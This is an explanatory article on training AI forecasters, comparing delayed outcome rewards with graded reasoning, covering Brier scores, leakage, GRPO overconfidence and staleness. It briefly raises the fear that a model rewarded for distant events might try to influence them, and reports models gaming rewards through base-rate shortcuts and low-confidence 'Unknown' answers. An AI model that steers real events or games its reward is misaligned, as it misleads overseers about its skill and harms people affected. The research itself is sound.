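# Training AI forecasters: rewarding delayed outcomes or grading the reasoning

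## How a forecasting model is trained and graded

Judgmental forecasting means assigning probabilities to future events that no established formula covers, such as an election result or whether a company will list its shares by March. Since the early 2020s, researchers and companies have built AI systems to do this. Most use a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which takes in a question and recent news about it, writes out some reasoning and ends with a probability. Training such a system to forecast better requires a signal that marks some answers as better than others. That signal can come from the outcome, once it is known, or from a judge who reads the reasoning on the day the model produces it and never learns the outcome.

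### One question and its parts

Suppose a regional airline, Calder Air, is short of cash, and on 1 March 2026 someone asks an AI model, "Will Calder Air be operating scheduled flights on 1 December 2026?" 1 March is the question date, and 1 December is the resolution date, when the answer becomes known and someone records it as yes or no. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same terms for a real question from December 2023, about whether SpaceX would launch a spacecraft into orbit and return it by June 2024. That question resolved in March, before its deadline. The airline question is about one fixed day, so the wait is nine months whatever the answer.

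A third date is the model's knowledge cutoff, the latest date covered by the text it learned from, say 31 October 2025. For anything between then and 1 March, the model depends on what a search tool retrieves. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines such a forecast as an estimate of P(Z = 1 | Iₜ), where Z is 1 if the answer turns out to be yes and Iₜ is the information available before time t, when the model answers. Time t must be earlier than the resolution date. Information from after t can leak in through a stray news article or through training data that already contain the outcome. The estimate is then partly a recollection. This is a danger mainly for replayed questions, which had already resolved before training began.

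The model gives a probability and a rationale, the written reasoning that goes with it. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs its own AI bots with a prompt that requires this reasoning first. Before giving a number, the model must write down how much time is left, what the outcome would be if nothing changed, one scenario that ends in "no" and one that ends in "yes". The prompt also advises giving extra weight to the status quo. For Calder Air, the model might write that nine months remain and the airline is flying today, that it could fail if a lender called in a loan before the summer revenue arrived, and that it could survive on a good summer or a merger. It might then give a probability of 70%.

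Most evaluations do not score the rationale. Prophet Arena, a live test that Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) describe in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, collects a short rationale with every forecast and stores it for later analysis, but scores only the probabilities.

### Scoring a probability

A single outcome can't show whether a 70% forecast was right or wrong, because events with that probability fail to happen three times in ten. A scoring rule instead assigns the forecast a number based on the stated probability and the outcome. The most common rule is the Brier score, (f − o)², where f is the probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 that Calder Air will be flying on 1 December scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the airline is flying and 0.7² = 0.49 if it is grounded. Someone who answers 0.5 to every question scores 0.25 each time,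 so 0.25 is a useful baseline for a forecaster with no skill.

The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and scores nearer zero are better. With natural logarithms, the forecast of 0.7 earns −0.36 if the airline flies and −1.20 if it does not. The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most on confident mistakes. If the event does not happen, raising the forecast from 0.99 to 0.999 moves the Brier score only from 0.980 to 0.998, because it cannot exceed 1. The same change lowers the logarithmic score from −4.6 to −6.9, and that score has no lower limit.

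Both rules are proper: stating one's true probability gives the best expected score. For the Brier score the proof is short. Let p be the forecaster's true probability and f the one the forecaster states. The expected score is

E = p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f²

= f² − 2pf + p

= (f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term of the last line is zero only when f = p, and the second does not depend on f. Moving a forecast away from p therefore adds the square of the difference to the expected penalty. At p = 0.7 the second term is 0.21, which is the lowest expected penalty for any forecaster with the same information.

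Some reasonable-looking rules lack this property. One is the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, |f − o|. If the true probability is 0.7, an honest forecast of 0.7 receives an average penalty of 0.42, while a forecast of 1 receives only 0.30, so training on this rule would push a model towards false confidence. The proof for the Brier score also assumes that the forecast f does not affect the true probability p. That assumption would fail if a published forecast could frighten Calder Air's lenders and so change p.

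Calibration is a property of many forecasts together. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70% of the events given a probability of 0.7 happen, about 20% of those given 0.2 happen, and so on. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. To compute it, one sorts the forecasts into bins by stated probability, finds the gap in each bin between the average forecast and the share of events that happened, and averages the gaps, normally weighting each bin by its number of forecasts. Suppose a model gives 0.9 to 40 events, of which 32 happen, and 0.3 to 60 events, of which 18 happen. The gaps are 0.1 and 0, so the error is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.04.

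A forecaster can have a low calibration error and still be uninformative. If 40% of all questions resolve "yes", a forecaster who answers 0.4 every time is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish one question from another. The average Brier score for those forecasts is 0.24. An equally well calibrated forecaster who gives half of the same questions 0.1 and the other half 0.7 scores 0.15. Statisticians call this ability to separate questions sharpness, and Xu and colleagues note that proper scoring rules reward both sharpness and calibration.

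### AI forecasters against people and markets

By late 2026 the best AI systems forecast about as well as the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months. The most direct evidence comes from tournaments in which Metaculus puts the same questions to AI bots and to ten professional forecasters, whose answers the bots cannot see. Metaculus compares the combined forecast of the ten best bots with that of the professionals, on a scale where zero means equal and a negative number means that the humans did better. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026, over 99 shared questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reported a summer score of −0.26, a gap far too small to show that the humans were really ahead. Individual professionals still took the top four places, and only the best bots matched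 the professionals as a group. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed several systems whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters', with one from the company Cassi AI at the top. However, the superforecasters had made their forecasts in 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that AI systems that keep improving should not be judged against a fixed set of past human forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and so has an interest in the matter, but the point is fair, and the institute lists it among its own caveats. The objection weakens the overall finding less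 than it might, because the Metaculus tournaments use new human forecasts and produce similar results.

Market prices are harder to beat. On a prediction market, people bet on events, and the price of a bet that pays 1 if the event happens serves as a probability. About half of ForecastBench's questions come from such markets and similar platforms, and forecasters see a recent price or crowd forecast with each of these questions. *The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026), compared 527 entries with the market price and found 442 significantly worse. None was demonstrably better after correcting for the number of comparisons. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Seeing the price raised the score of ForecastBench's own baseline models from 51.5 to 68.1, on an index where answering 50% every time earns 50. Copying the price would have earned 70.93.

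Nearly all of this concerns short horizons. An AI won the Metaculus Cup on 5 September 2026, ahead of hundreds of entrants, but the cup covers only four months and its human entrants are not necessarily the world's best, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Calder Air's nine-month horizon is longer than the cup's. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) reports that about a year earlier, AI forecasters did markedly worse on conditional questions (if one thing happens, how likely is another?), and that experts still rated them below top superforecasters on such questions.

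### Training by reward

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters, written together as θ. For a given prompt x they determine how likely the model is to produce each possible answer y, a probability written πθ(y | x). Because the program draws answers at random from this distribution, the same question put several times yields different rationales and different numbers. Each answer receives a reward r, and training shifts the parameters so that answers with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less so. With N sampled answers and an average reward of r̄, the basic update, which researchers call a policy gradient, is

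θ ← θ + α · (1/N) Σᵢ (rᵢ − r̄) ∇θ log πθ(yᵢ | x).

The last factor, ∇θ log πθ(yᵢ | x), is the direction in which changing the parameters slightly raises the probability of answer i fastest. The bracket determines whether training moves the parameters along that direction or against it, and how far. The learning rate α keeps each step small. Working systems refine this method but use the same principle.

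The effect of training then depends on where the reward, r, comes from. An outcome reward is calculated from the forecast and the outcome, for instance as the Brier score with its sign reversed so that higher is better. For Calder Air, it arrives on 1 December, a reward delay of nine months. For a reasoning reward, a person or a second AI model reads the rationale on 1 March and marks it without knowing the outcome, usually against a rubric (a written list of criteria). Here are four invented answers to the airline question with both kinds of reward.

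| Basis of the rationale | Probability | Outcome reward if the airline flies | Outcome reward if it is grounded | Reasoning reward (mark out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One press report of a rescue loan | 0.9 | −0.01 | −0.81 | 4 |
| Cash, debts and the record of similar airlines | 0.7 | −0.09 | −0.49 | 8 |
| The same factors, with more doubt about the summer | 0.6 | −0.16 | −0.36 | 7 |
| A rumour of insolvency, taken as fact | 0.3 | −0.49 | −0.09 | 5 |
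| Average | | −0.19 | −0.44 | 6 |

The outcome reward most strongly reinforces the answer built on a single press report if the airline flies, and the one built on a rumour if it is grounded. The grader scores the second answer highest in either case, because it marks the answers nine months before the outcome is known. Whichever reward the trainers use, the update acts on the whole answer at once, including the good sentences, the bad ones and the final number. Working out which parts deserved credit or blame is called the credit assignment problem.

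Both ways of rewarding a forecasting model have drawbacks. The outcome reward ties training to what actually happens, but it comes late and depends heavily on luck. Some researchers also fear that a model rewarded for distant events may develop goals about such events and try to influence them. The reasoning reward is available within minutes and keeps training myopic, meaning that nothing that happens after the grader's verdict affects the reward. But it favors whatever the grader finds convincing, and a model that forecasts badly can still make a convincing case for a 70% probability.

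## Rewarding forecasts by what happened

A trainer can't reward a forecast by its outcome until the outcome is known. The trainer could ask a model about Calder Air on 1 March, store the answers and score them on 1 December, but newer models would probably have surpassed that model by then. Waiting gives feedback too slowly for training, as Chandak, Goel and colleagues argue in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (2025). Most studies, including theirs, instead use replayed questions, whose outcomes are already known, ideally about events from after the model's knowledge cutoff.

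### Replaying a resolved question

In January 2027, trainers could add the Calder Air question to a training set, along with its outcome and the material a forecaster could have read by 1 March 2026. The model would receive the question and this material, without the outcome, and write several forecasts (between 4 and 32 in the studies below), each with its own rationale. A program would then score each probability against the outcome and use the scores to update the model. This would shorten the reward delay from nine months to the length of one training step.

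Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, a tutorial from a company that runs a model-training service, includes a real forecasting question. The model receives six background summaries and a cutoff of midday on 8 July 2025, and must give the probability that Real Madrid will beat Paris Saint-Germain the next day. Real Madrid did not win. The reward is one minus the Brier score, so a forecast of 0.4 would have earned 0.84.

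A model can also forecast a replayed question from more than one date. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) built a training environment from 1,568 resolved events on the prediction market Polymarket, where a model can forecast the same event again as the news changes. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this environment to get several rewards from one outcome.

However, replay limits how long a question can run, because the question date and resolution date must both fall between the model's knowledge cutoff and the day of training. A model with a cutoff of 31 October 2025 that is trained in early January 2027 has a 14-month window. A question that resolves within a week could start almost anywhere in that window, but a nine-month question has to start in the first five months. An older model has a longer window, but Lee and colleagues note that it is also less capable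 and knows less about recent events. They add that questions from a single period share its conditions, so a model trained on questions from a boom may forecast badly in a recession.

### Keeping later information out

Replay works only if the model doesn't know the outcome. A model that remembers the answer can give it without searching or reasoning, so training on that question teaches it neither. Knowledge cutoffs are often uncertain. Alibaba has published none for its Qwen3 models, and when Chandak and colleagues asked, the models usually answered October 2023 or June 2024. The team's training questions resolve from January 2024 onwards, so the model may have known some of the answers. The team accepted this in training but tested the model only on events from May 2025 onwards, after Alibaba had released it.

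Search results can also leak later information. Filtering by publication date does not fully prevent this, because publishers edit articles afterwards and later events can influence which old articles rank highly. Chandak and colleagues therefore used fixed monthly snapshots of news sites and gave the model nothing from the last month before resolution. Ye and colleagues indexed 18.8 million news articles in *Forecast-Dojo* and showed the model only those dated on or before the forecast date. If an article had no usable date, they used the day a web crawler collected it.

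Trainers who let the model search the live web need stricter checks. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) block prediction-market sites, delete search results and individual lines dated after the cutoff, and have a second AI model read the rest. The second model catches undated pages and indirect hints, but such filters can also remove legitimate evidence.

A training question can reveal its own answer. To produce enough questions, researchers often have an AI model write them from news articles that already report the outcome. Chandak and colleagues started with about 248,000 articles and 745,000 draft questions and kept 52,183. Over 40% of the questions that had passed their first checks contained the answer, despite instructions to avoid this. To measure the effect of these leaks, they trained the same model on different versions of the data. The model became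 worse at forecasting when trained on 30,000 unfiltered questions, improved with 30,000 questions rewritten to remove leaks, and improved more with 10,000 fully filtered ones. One likely explanation is that the unfiltered questions taught the model to look for the answer in the prompt.

Even the choice of resolved questions can reveal their answers. In a dataset assembled in January 2027, the question "Will Calder Air file for insolvency before 2028?" can appear as resolved only if the airline has already filed, so every such question has the answer "yes". Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, removed this clue from their test set by keeping only questions whose scheduled closing date had passed. They also set the date of every test forecast after the last resolution in the training data, so that training could not reveal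 anything about the test period.

### Results on yes/no questions

Turtel and colleagues trained a model with 14 billion parameters, small by commercial standards, on 10,000 Polymarket questions. Each prompt contained news headlines from before a randomly chosen forecast date. They used each question once, in chronological order, and set the reward to the negative Brier score.

They compared several training algorithms. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used one, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and then divides by the group's standard deviation. A modified version leaves out the division. ReMax also leaves it out, and subtracts a learned estimate of the reward instead of the group average. Later runs added 100,000 questions that an AI system had generated from news and similar sources. These are the results on 1,265 test questions:

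| Forecaster | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Modified GRPO | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| OpenAI's o1, a much larger model | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training closed about two fifths of the gap between the original model and the market. In a simulation that bet one share on every question, the ReMax system made $52 on stakes of $433, while o1 made $39. Nearly all the profit came from questions the market priced between 40% and 60%. In the larger runs, the trainers also deducted points for gibberish and could add some for a good explanation, so the reward did not depend only on outcomes.

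Some of the same researchers got a larger improvement from fewer questions. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, on 5,120 questions generated from news. They used the logarithmic score and GRPO without the division. A separate AI model determined the outcomes from later news without seeing the forecasts. On 293 Metaculus questions, the Brier score fell from 0.247 to 0.179 and the calibration error from 0.217 to 0.104. A model seven times larger, without this training, had a Brier score of 0.211. On 500 generated questions, the Brier score fell from 0.243 to 0.198. Taking the median of seven forecasts from Qwen3-32B before this training made little difference on either set.

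The forecasting company Mantic applied the method to a stronger model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and described the results in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (March 2026). AI research agents first collected background on about 10,000 questions. The model then described scenarios in which the event might happen, with a distribution of dates for each, and software calculated the probability that the event would happen before the deadline. Mantic used the Brier score as the reward because training was less stable with the logarithmic score, possibly because that score has no lower limit.

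On a Metaculus scale where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100, training raised Mantic's model from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best commercial models in the comparison. Without the research and the scenario tools, training added 3 points instead of 7. The model could have picked up hints about the test questions from later outcomes in its training data, because the training questions run to December 2025 and the test questions come from a tournament in spring 2025. The test questions themselves were new to the model, but Mantic describes no step to prevent such hints.

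A live test was less encouraging. *Scaffolding vs reinforcement finetuning for ai forecasting*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes entering a fine-tuned version of OpenAI's o4-mini in a four-week Metaculus tournament in autumn 2025. The model beat a simpler baseline on numeric questions, averaging 14.59 points against 9.25, but lost on yes/no questions, with −0.7 against 2.4. The author warns that the sample was small.

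### Open questions, live searches and a failed run

Chandak and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters to produce the answer itself as well as a probability. A typical question was who would become Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. They used GRPO without the division, sampled eight forecasts per question and went through the data five times. The trained model answered 33% of 302 test questions correctly. Its Brier score was better than that of gpt-oss-120b, a model about 15 times its size, although several larger models gave more correct answers. Accuracy improved along with calibration, which is good evidence that outcome rewards can teach a model more than caution.

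Unlike the earlier studies, where someone else chose the news the model read, Afifi and colleagues let the model search for itself so that the reward would also train its searching. They used Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which uses 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters at a time, and allowed it up to three web searches per question. They trained it with GRPO in one pass through 2,113 Polymarket questions. The model learned to make fewer search attempts, down from 3.8 to 2.25 per question, and to submit a forecast nearly every time, up from 79% of the time. Its calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128.

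The trained model's Brier score was 0.254, against 0.256 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Afifi and colleagues present the result as a win over leading commercial models, but the difference is too small to mean much on 265 questions. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, better than either model. The questions were hard, since the researchers had kept only those with a market price between 10% and 90%, and the models could not see that price. Still, the market scored 0.189 on the same questions.

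In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2026) trained models of up to 14 billion parameters on resolved questions from Metaculus and Manifold, another forecasting site, and let them look up old versions of Wikipedia pages. The training failed, and the models ended up answering 50% to every question. Levy blamed the randomness of single outcomes and tested this explanation with arithmetic problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. In one version, the reward compared the model's answer with the true one. In another, it compared the model's answer only with the result of a random draw, which came up "yes" 60% of the time if the true answer was 60. The models solved about 75% of the problems with the exact reward, 65% with the random one, and 67.5% when rewarded only for correct formatting.

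Levy's most successful runs rewarded agreement with the current Polymarket price on 512 open questions, rather than with outcomes. Small Qwen models trained this way came closer to the market than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. This shows that a model can learn to imitate a market, but not that it can forecast events better than one. The failure of the outcome-based runs is weaker evidence against outcome rewards than it first appeared, because those runs kept GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which distorts probabilities. Levy acknowledged this in a note of October 2026 and regretted the choice.

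### Why probabilities collapse to 0 or 1

The division seems harmless, because it only puts the rewards for different questions on a common scale. A small example shows the problem. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7 and the model samples two forecasts, 0.85 and 0.95. Both are too high, so training should favor 0.85. If the event happens, 0.95 earns 0.01 more than the average of the two. If it does not, 0.95 earns 0.09 less. On average, its advantage is

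0.7 × 0.01 − 0.3 × 0.09 = −0.02,

and training correctly makes it less likely. The standard deviation of the two rewards is 0.01 if the event happens and 0.09 if it does not. Dividing by it turns the gain into +1 and the loss into −1, and the average becomes

0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = +0.4.

Training now favors the worse forecast, because the large penalty for a confident mistake has disappeared and only which side wins more often matters. In groups of two, the higher forecast gains whenever the true probability is above 0.5, so repeated updates push the model towards certainty.

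Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found this effect in larger groups too. They simulated 10,000 questions in 20 categories with known probabilities. Plain GRPO pushed the forecasts to the highest or lowest value available, with a calibration error of 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division. When they trained a language model to predict the results of gene experiments, the error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. The share of forecasts on the correct side of 50% hardly changed, so someone who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem. Ye and colleagues show in *AlphaBet* that with more than two possible outcomes, the division can distort probabilities in other directions too.

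The same thing happened with real events. In the Polymarket study, plain GRPO put 39.3% of forecasts below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0 or 1. In one rationale, the model concluded that "unless I'm missing something, the probability is 1". Without the division, the share of these extreme forecasts fell to 7.9%, but some answers mixed English with Chinese or turned into gibberish, so Turtel and colleagues added the penalties for bad text.

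Lee and colleagues see a problem in the reward itself, which they call the "simple reward structure" problem. In mathematics or programming, a model rarely reaches the right answer without sound steps. A forecasting model can move its probability closer to 0 or 1 and get a higher reward whenever it happens to be on the right side. The problem gets worse when the model sees the same questions repeatedly, because each recorded outcome is 0 or 1 even if the best possible forecast was 60%, and similar events are too rare to provide many counterexamples. Lee and colleagues regard extreme forecasts as a sign that the model has stopped searching and reasoning properly, and suggest stopping training early or adding a reward for reasoning.

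The experiments suggest that the division was the main cause of the overconfidence. The plain GRPO model was trained on each question only once, so it could not have become overconfident by memorizing outcomes, and removing the division largely fixed the problem. Repetition may still be a risk. Turtel and colleagues warn that several passes through the same questions cause severe overfitting, but Chandak and colleagues made five passes through a much larger dataset without the division, and calibration improved. An extreme forecast is also not always a mistake, since 1% would be a sensible answer if Calder Air had already sold its aircraft.

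### Lucky guesses and base rates

Fixing the algorithm does not solve the other problem that Lee and colleagues describe, which is that an outcome reward ignores how the model reached its forecast. Afifi and colleagues give an example. In a test set in June 2026, their trained model had to forecast whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of the month. The leak filter blocked both pages it tried to open. The model then reasoned from Trump's first term and listed his "current campaign positions" as an unknown, 19 months after the election. It answered 20%, no meeting took place, and the forecast earned 0.96 out of 1. In training, that reward would have reinforced the confusion about the date along with the rest of the reasoning.

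Over many questions, better reasoning should earn more reward on average, and the errors should average out. How many questions this takes depends partly on their format. Chandak and colleagues argue that yes/no questions are especially noisy because even bad reasoning gives the right answer about half the time, whereas it seldom produces the right name on an open question. In a comparison with 20,000 questions of each kind, yes/no training barely improved the model's score on open questions (from −0.009 to 0.004, where higher is better), while training on open questions raised it to 0.086. But training on open questions alone did not help on yes/no questions from Metaculus. The model may have learned the format it practiced, so the comparison is only weak evidence about lucky guesses.

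A model can also use base rates as a shortcut. Most events that people ask about don't happen. In the Metaculus tournament before the one Mantic used for its test, only 18.8% of comparable questions resolved "yes". If that share holds, a forecaster who answers 18.8% to every question gets a Brier score of 0.188 × 0.812 = 0.153. Using base rates is good practice, but a model that has learned only to use them won't help with Calder Air.

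Mantic reports that the shortcut of answering 18.8% to every test question scored 22.3 points, almost half of the trained model's 45.8. The model scored 38.6 before training, so its forecasts were already much better than the base rate. In the Thinking Machines tutorial, Qwen3.8-27B improved from 0.800 to 0.829, while always giving the training set's base rate scored 0.771. The results in *Future-as-Label* are harder to interpret because Turtel and colleagues compare their model with other models but not with a constant forecast. If 23% of their Metaculus questions resolved "yes", a constant forecast of 23% would have matched the trained model's 0.179.

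Open questions have no useful base rate, but a model can avoid losing points on them by giving a non-answer with almost no confidence. In the scoring rule that Chandak and colleagues use, an answer with stated probability q earns 2q − q² if it is right and −q² if it is wrong. If the answer has a true chance c of being right, the best choice is q = c, and the expected reward is c². A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore has an expected reward of only 0.01, hardly more than the 0 for a non-answer. A model trained on this reward answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of cases. The researchers then added one point for every correct answer, which raised the expected reward for the 10% guess to 0.11 and left the best q unchanged. "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%, and both accuracy and the Brier score improved.

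### How far ahead the training questions look

None of these studies reports training a model on questions that take many months to resolve. The longest horizon any of them states for its training forecasts is 90 days.

| Study | Time from forecast to resolution in training |
|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, Polymarket study | No figures; a random date between a market's opening and its scheduled close |
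| Turtel and colleagues, *Future-as-Label* | Days to several weeks |
| Thinking Machines, Mantic's study | Not stated; all questions date from August 2024 to December 2025 |
| Chandak and colleagues | News stops one month before resolution |
| Afifi and colleagues | 7 to 90 days |
| Levy, runs on outcomes | Not stated |
| Ye and colleagues, *Forecast-Dojo* | At most nine months, because events had to open and close within that period |

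The Polymarket and Mantic data may include some longer-term questions, but neither study reports results for them separately. The Polymarket examples that Turtel and colleagues quote concern a football match, a product launch and the temperature in London on particular days. The month without news in the study by Chandak and colleagues makes forecasting seem somewhat harder than it was, because the question text itself can contain later information, such as that Ukraine's parliament is about to vote.

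Replay delivers the reward immediately, so even a nine-month question would not have required a nine-month wait. The experiments show that models can learn from outcomes that were days or weeks away on the simulated forecast date, but they do not test learning from rewards that arrive months later.

The only results for distant events concern consistency. Chandak and colleagues tested whether their trained model gave consistent probabilities for related questions that resolve as late as 2028. Violations that would let a bettor make a guaranteed profit fell by 44% according to the main text, but by 15% according to the detailed table. The model got worse on one of the simplest checks, that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%. Consistency is also a weak substitute for accuracy, because a forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes that check perfectly.

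## What delay and noise do to learning

Outcome rewards cause three difficulties that are easy to confuse. The reward for a nine-month forecast comes nine months late. It is noisy because it depends on a single event that could have gone either way. It is also just one number for an answer that may contain a dozen searches, a page of reasoning and a final probability. Each difficulty can occur without the others. A question about tomorrow's weather has hardly any delay but plenty of noise. A computer can check a long mathematical proof immediately and without error, but a verdict of "wrong" doesn't show which step failed. Replayed questions remove the delay but not the other two difficulties.

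### Training on live questions

A trainer who waited nine months for outcomes before each update would make four updates in three years. A run of 300 updates, which is not long, would take 225 years.

With a delay of one day, live training is practical. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that collects upcoming events from 72 websites, turns them into yes/no questions and keeps 500 a day. One question is whether the highest temperature in Dallas on 18 April will be 84–85°F. At 20:00 the model searches the web and makes four forecasts for each question, and the system stores the full record of every attempt. At 20:30 the next day, the system looks up the outcomes, adds a reward (the negative Brier score) to the stored records and uses them to update the model. The model makes its forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes, so the outcomes can't leak into them.

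Even with a one-day schedule, an average of 35.65% of questions had no outcome available at the planned time, because a source published late or an event did not take place as planned. The team discarded these questions, although some answers would have appeared a few days later.

Han and colleagues trained three small models (3 to 8 billion parameters) for eight days and tested the version saved after each day on the same 500 new questions. Accuracy, Brier score and calibration generally improved from one day to the next, with gains in most subject areas. The trained models also did better on a separate test that included multiple-choice and numeric questions.

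This is good evidence that a model can learn from rewards that arrive after it has answered, but weaker evidence that the models learned to forecast. Questions like the one about Dallas seldom resolve "yes", so the base-rate shortcut may explain part of the gains. The main comparison is with the same models before training, and the models could also look up prediction-market prices. Han and colleagues list longer delays as an unsolved problem.

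### Answers from an older model

A trainer could keep working despite a nine-month delay by asking 500 new questions every day. After nine months, a batch of outcomes would arrive daily, and about 137,000 questions would be awaiting outcomes at any time. But at ten updates a day, the model would go through about 2,700 updates between giving an answer and receiving the reward for it. The first update would come in month nine, so the trainer would not see outcomes for an updated model's answers until month 18.

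Researchers call this problem staleness, and they call training on another model's answers off-policy. The basic update from the first section assumes that the answers are a fair sample of what the current model would write. Answers from March are a sample of what the March model would write. The standard correction is importance sampling, which *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) describes in terms of a sampler, μ, that wrote the answers and a learner, π, that the trainer is updating. Each answer y to a prompt x gets the weight

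w = π(y | x) / μ(y | x).

If the March model had a 20% chance of writing a certain answer and the current model has a 5% chance, the answer counts for a quarter. The weights make the average come out right, because

Σ μ(y | x) · w · r(y) = Σ π(y | x) · r(y),

where r is the reward and the sums run over all possible answers.

The weights can become extreme. A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the probability of the answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each of 500 tokens is 1% more likely under the current model than under the old one, the weight is 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145. If each is 1% less likely, the weight is about 0.007. A few answers then dominate the update. *BRACE* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure of older corrections on long agent tasks to this exponential drift. Most current systems therefore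 weight each token separately and limit the weights, which makes the correction less exact but much steadier. They also cap the age of the answers, according to *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026). A trainer can't do this when the outcome takes nine months to arrive.

Staleness does measurable harm well before 2,700 updates. In *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026), average accuracy fell for all three algorithms tested when the number of updates per batch of answers rose from 4 to 16. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained small Llama models on mathematics without any correction and refreshed the answering model only every 8, 16 or 32 updates. Doubling this interval roughly halved the largest learning rate at which training remained stable. Some runs improved at first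 and then collapsed, in one case after 320 updates.

If this rule also holds for much longer delays, the number of updates during the delay, multiplied by the learning rate, must stay below a fixed limit. A forecasting model could then change only by a limited amount in each nine-month period, however many questions were pending. Adding questions would make each update more reliable but would not allow more rounds of learning.

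Corrections raise that limit. *COPC* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ignores tokens whose probability has changed too much since the model wrote them. It also corrects the credit for early steps, which would otherwise depend on how the old model continued from them. On a task that required searching Wikipedia, most competing methods collapsed late in training, while COPC remained stable and answered 44.6% of questions correctly, against 41.8% for the best competitor. On mathematics problems, it also worked with answers 64 updates old. Zhao and colleagues report stable training at 50 updates. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) traces the collapses to tokens that the update penalizes even though the current model already rarely produces them, and finds that stale answers otherwise still contain useful information. None of these experiments involved forecasting, and 64 updates is far fewer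 than 2,700.

A simpler solution is to save the question and the evidence instead of the answer, then give both to the current model once the question has resolved. Training then uses the current model's answers, and the nine-month wait only delays the supply of questions.

### How little one outcome reveals

Noise remains even if the reward is instant. Take an event with a true probability of 0.7, one forecaster who says 0.7 and another who says 0.6. On the Brier score, the better forecaster leads by 0.07 if the event happens and trails by 0.13 if it does not. The average lead is

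0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01.

The two possible results are 0.2 apart, so the standard deviation is 0.2 × √(0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.092. That is nine times the average lead. Over n independent questions of this kind, the standard error of the average is 0.092/√n, and the lead equals two standard errors when

n = (2 × 0.092 / 0.01)² ≈ 340.

With 340 questions, the chance that the observed lead will be that large is still only about 50%. After 100 questions, the worse forecaster is still ahead about 12% of the time. *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by a Metaculus employee, similarly concludes that with 100 questions, even a fairly large difference in skill is statistically significant less than half the time.

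The same arithmetic applies to training. If a model samples forecasts of 0.7 and 0.6 for this event, the update favors the worse forecast 30% of the time. When it does, it favors that forecast by almost twice as much as it favors the better one the rest of the time. Only more events can reduce this noise, because all forecasts about Calder Air share one outcome, no matter how many the model samples. Mathematics problems don't have this noise, because the correct answer earns the reward every time.

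A few thousand questions most likely improved the models in the previous section so much because their mistakes were large and widespread. Detecting that a forecaster is always off by d takes 16p(1 − p)/d² questions. At p = 0.7, that is only 37 questions for an error of 0.3, but 1,344 for an error of 0.05. A general habit of overconfidence affects every forecast, so every outcome helps to correct it, while a mistaken belief about how lenders treat regional airlines affects very few forecasts.

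Lee and colleagues call this second problem sparsity, citing presidential elections, which a country holds only every few years. They suggest training on market prices where similar events are rare and on outcomes where they are common, and they also recommend combining the two. As a rough calculation, if a market consistently misjudges some type of event by 0.1, and the true probability is 0.7, the average of the outcomes becomes more accurate than the market price after about 21 events (the variance of a single outcome, 0.21, divided by the square of the market's error, 0.01). With fewer events, luck in the outcomes causes more error than the market's bias.

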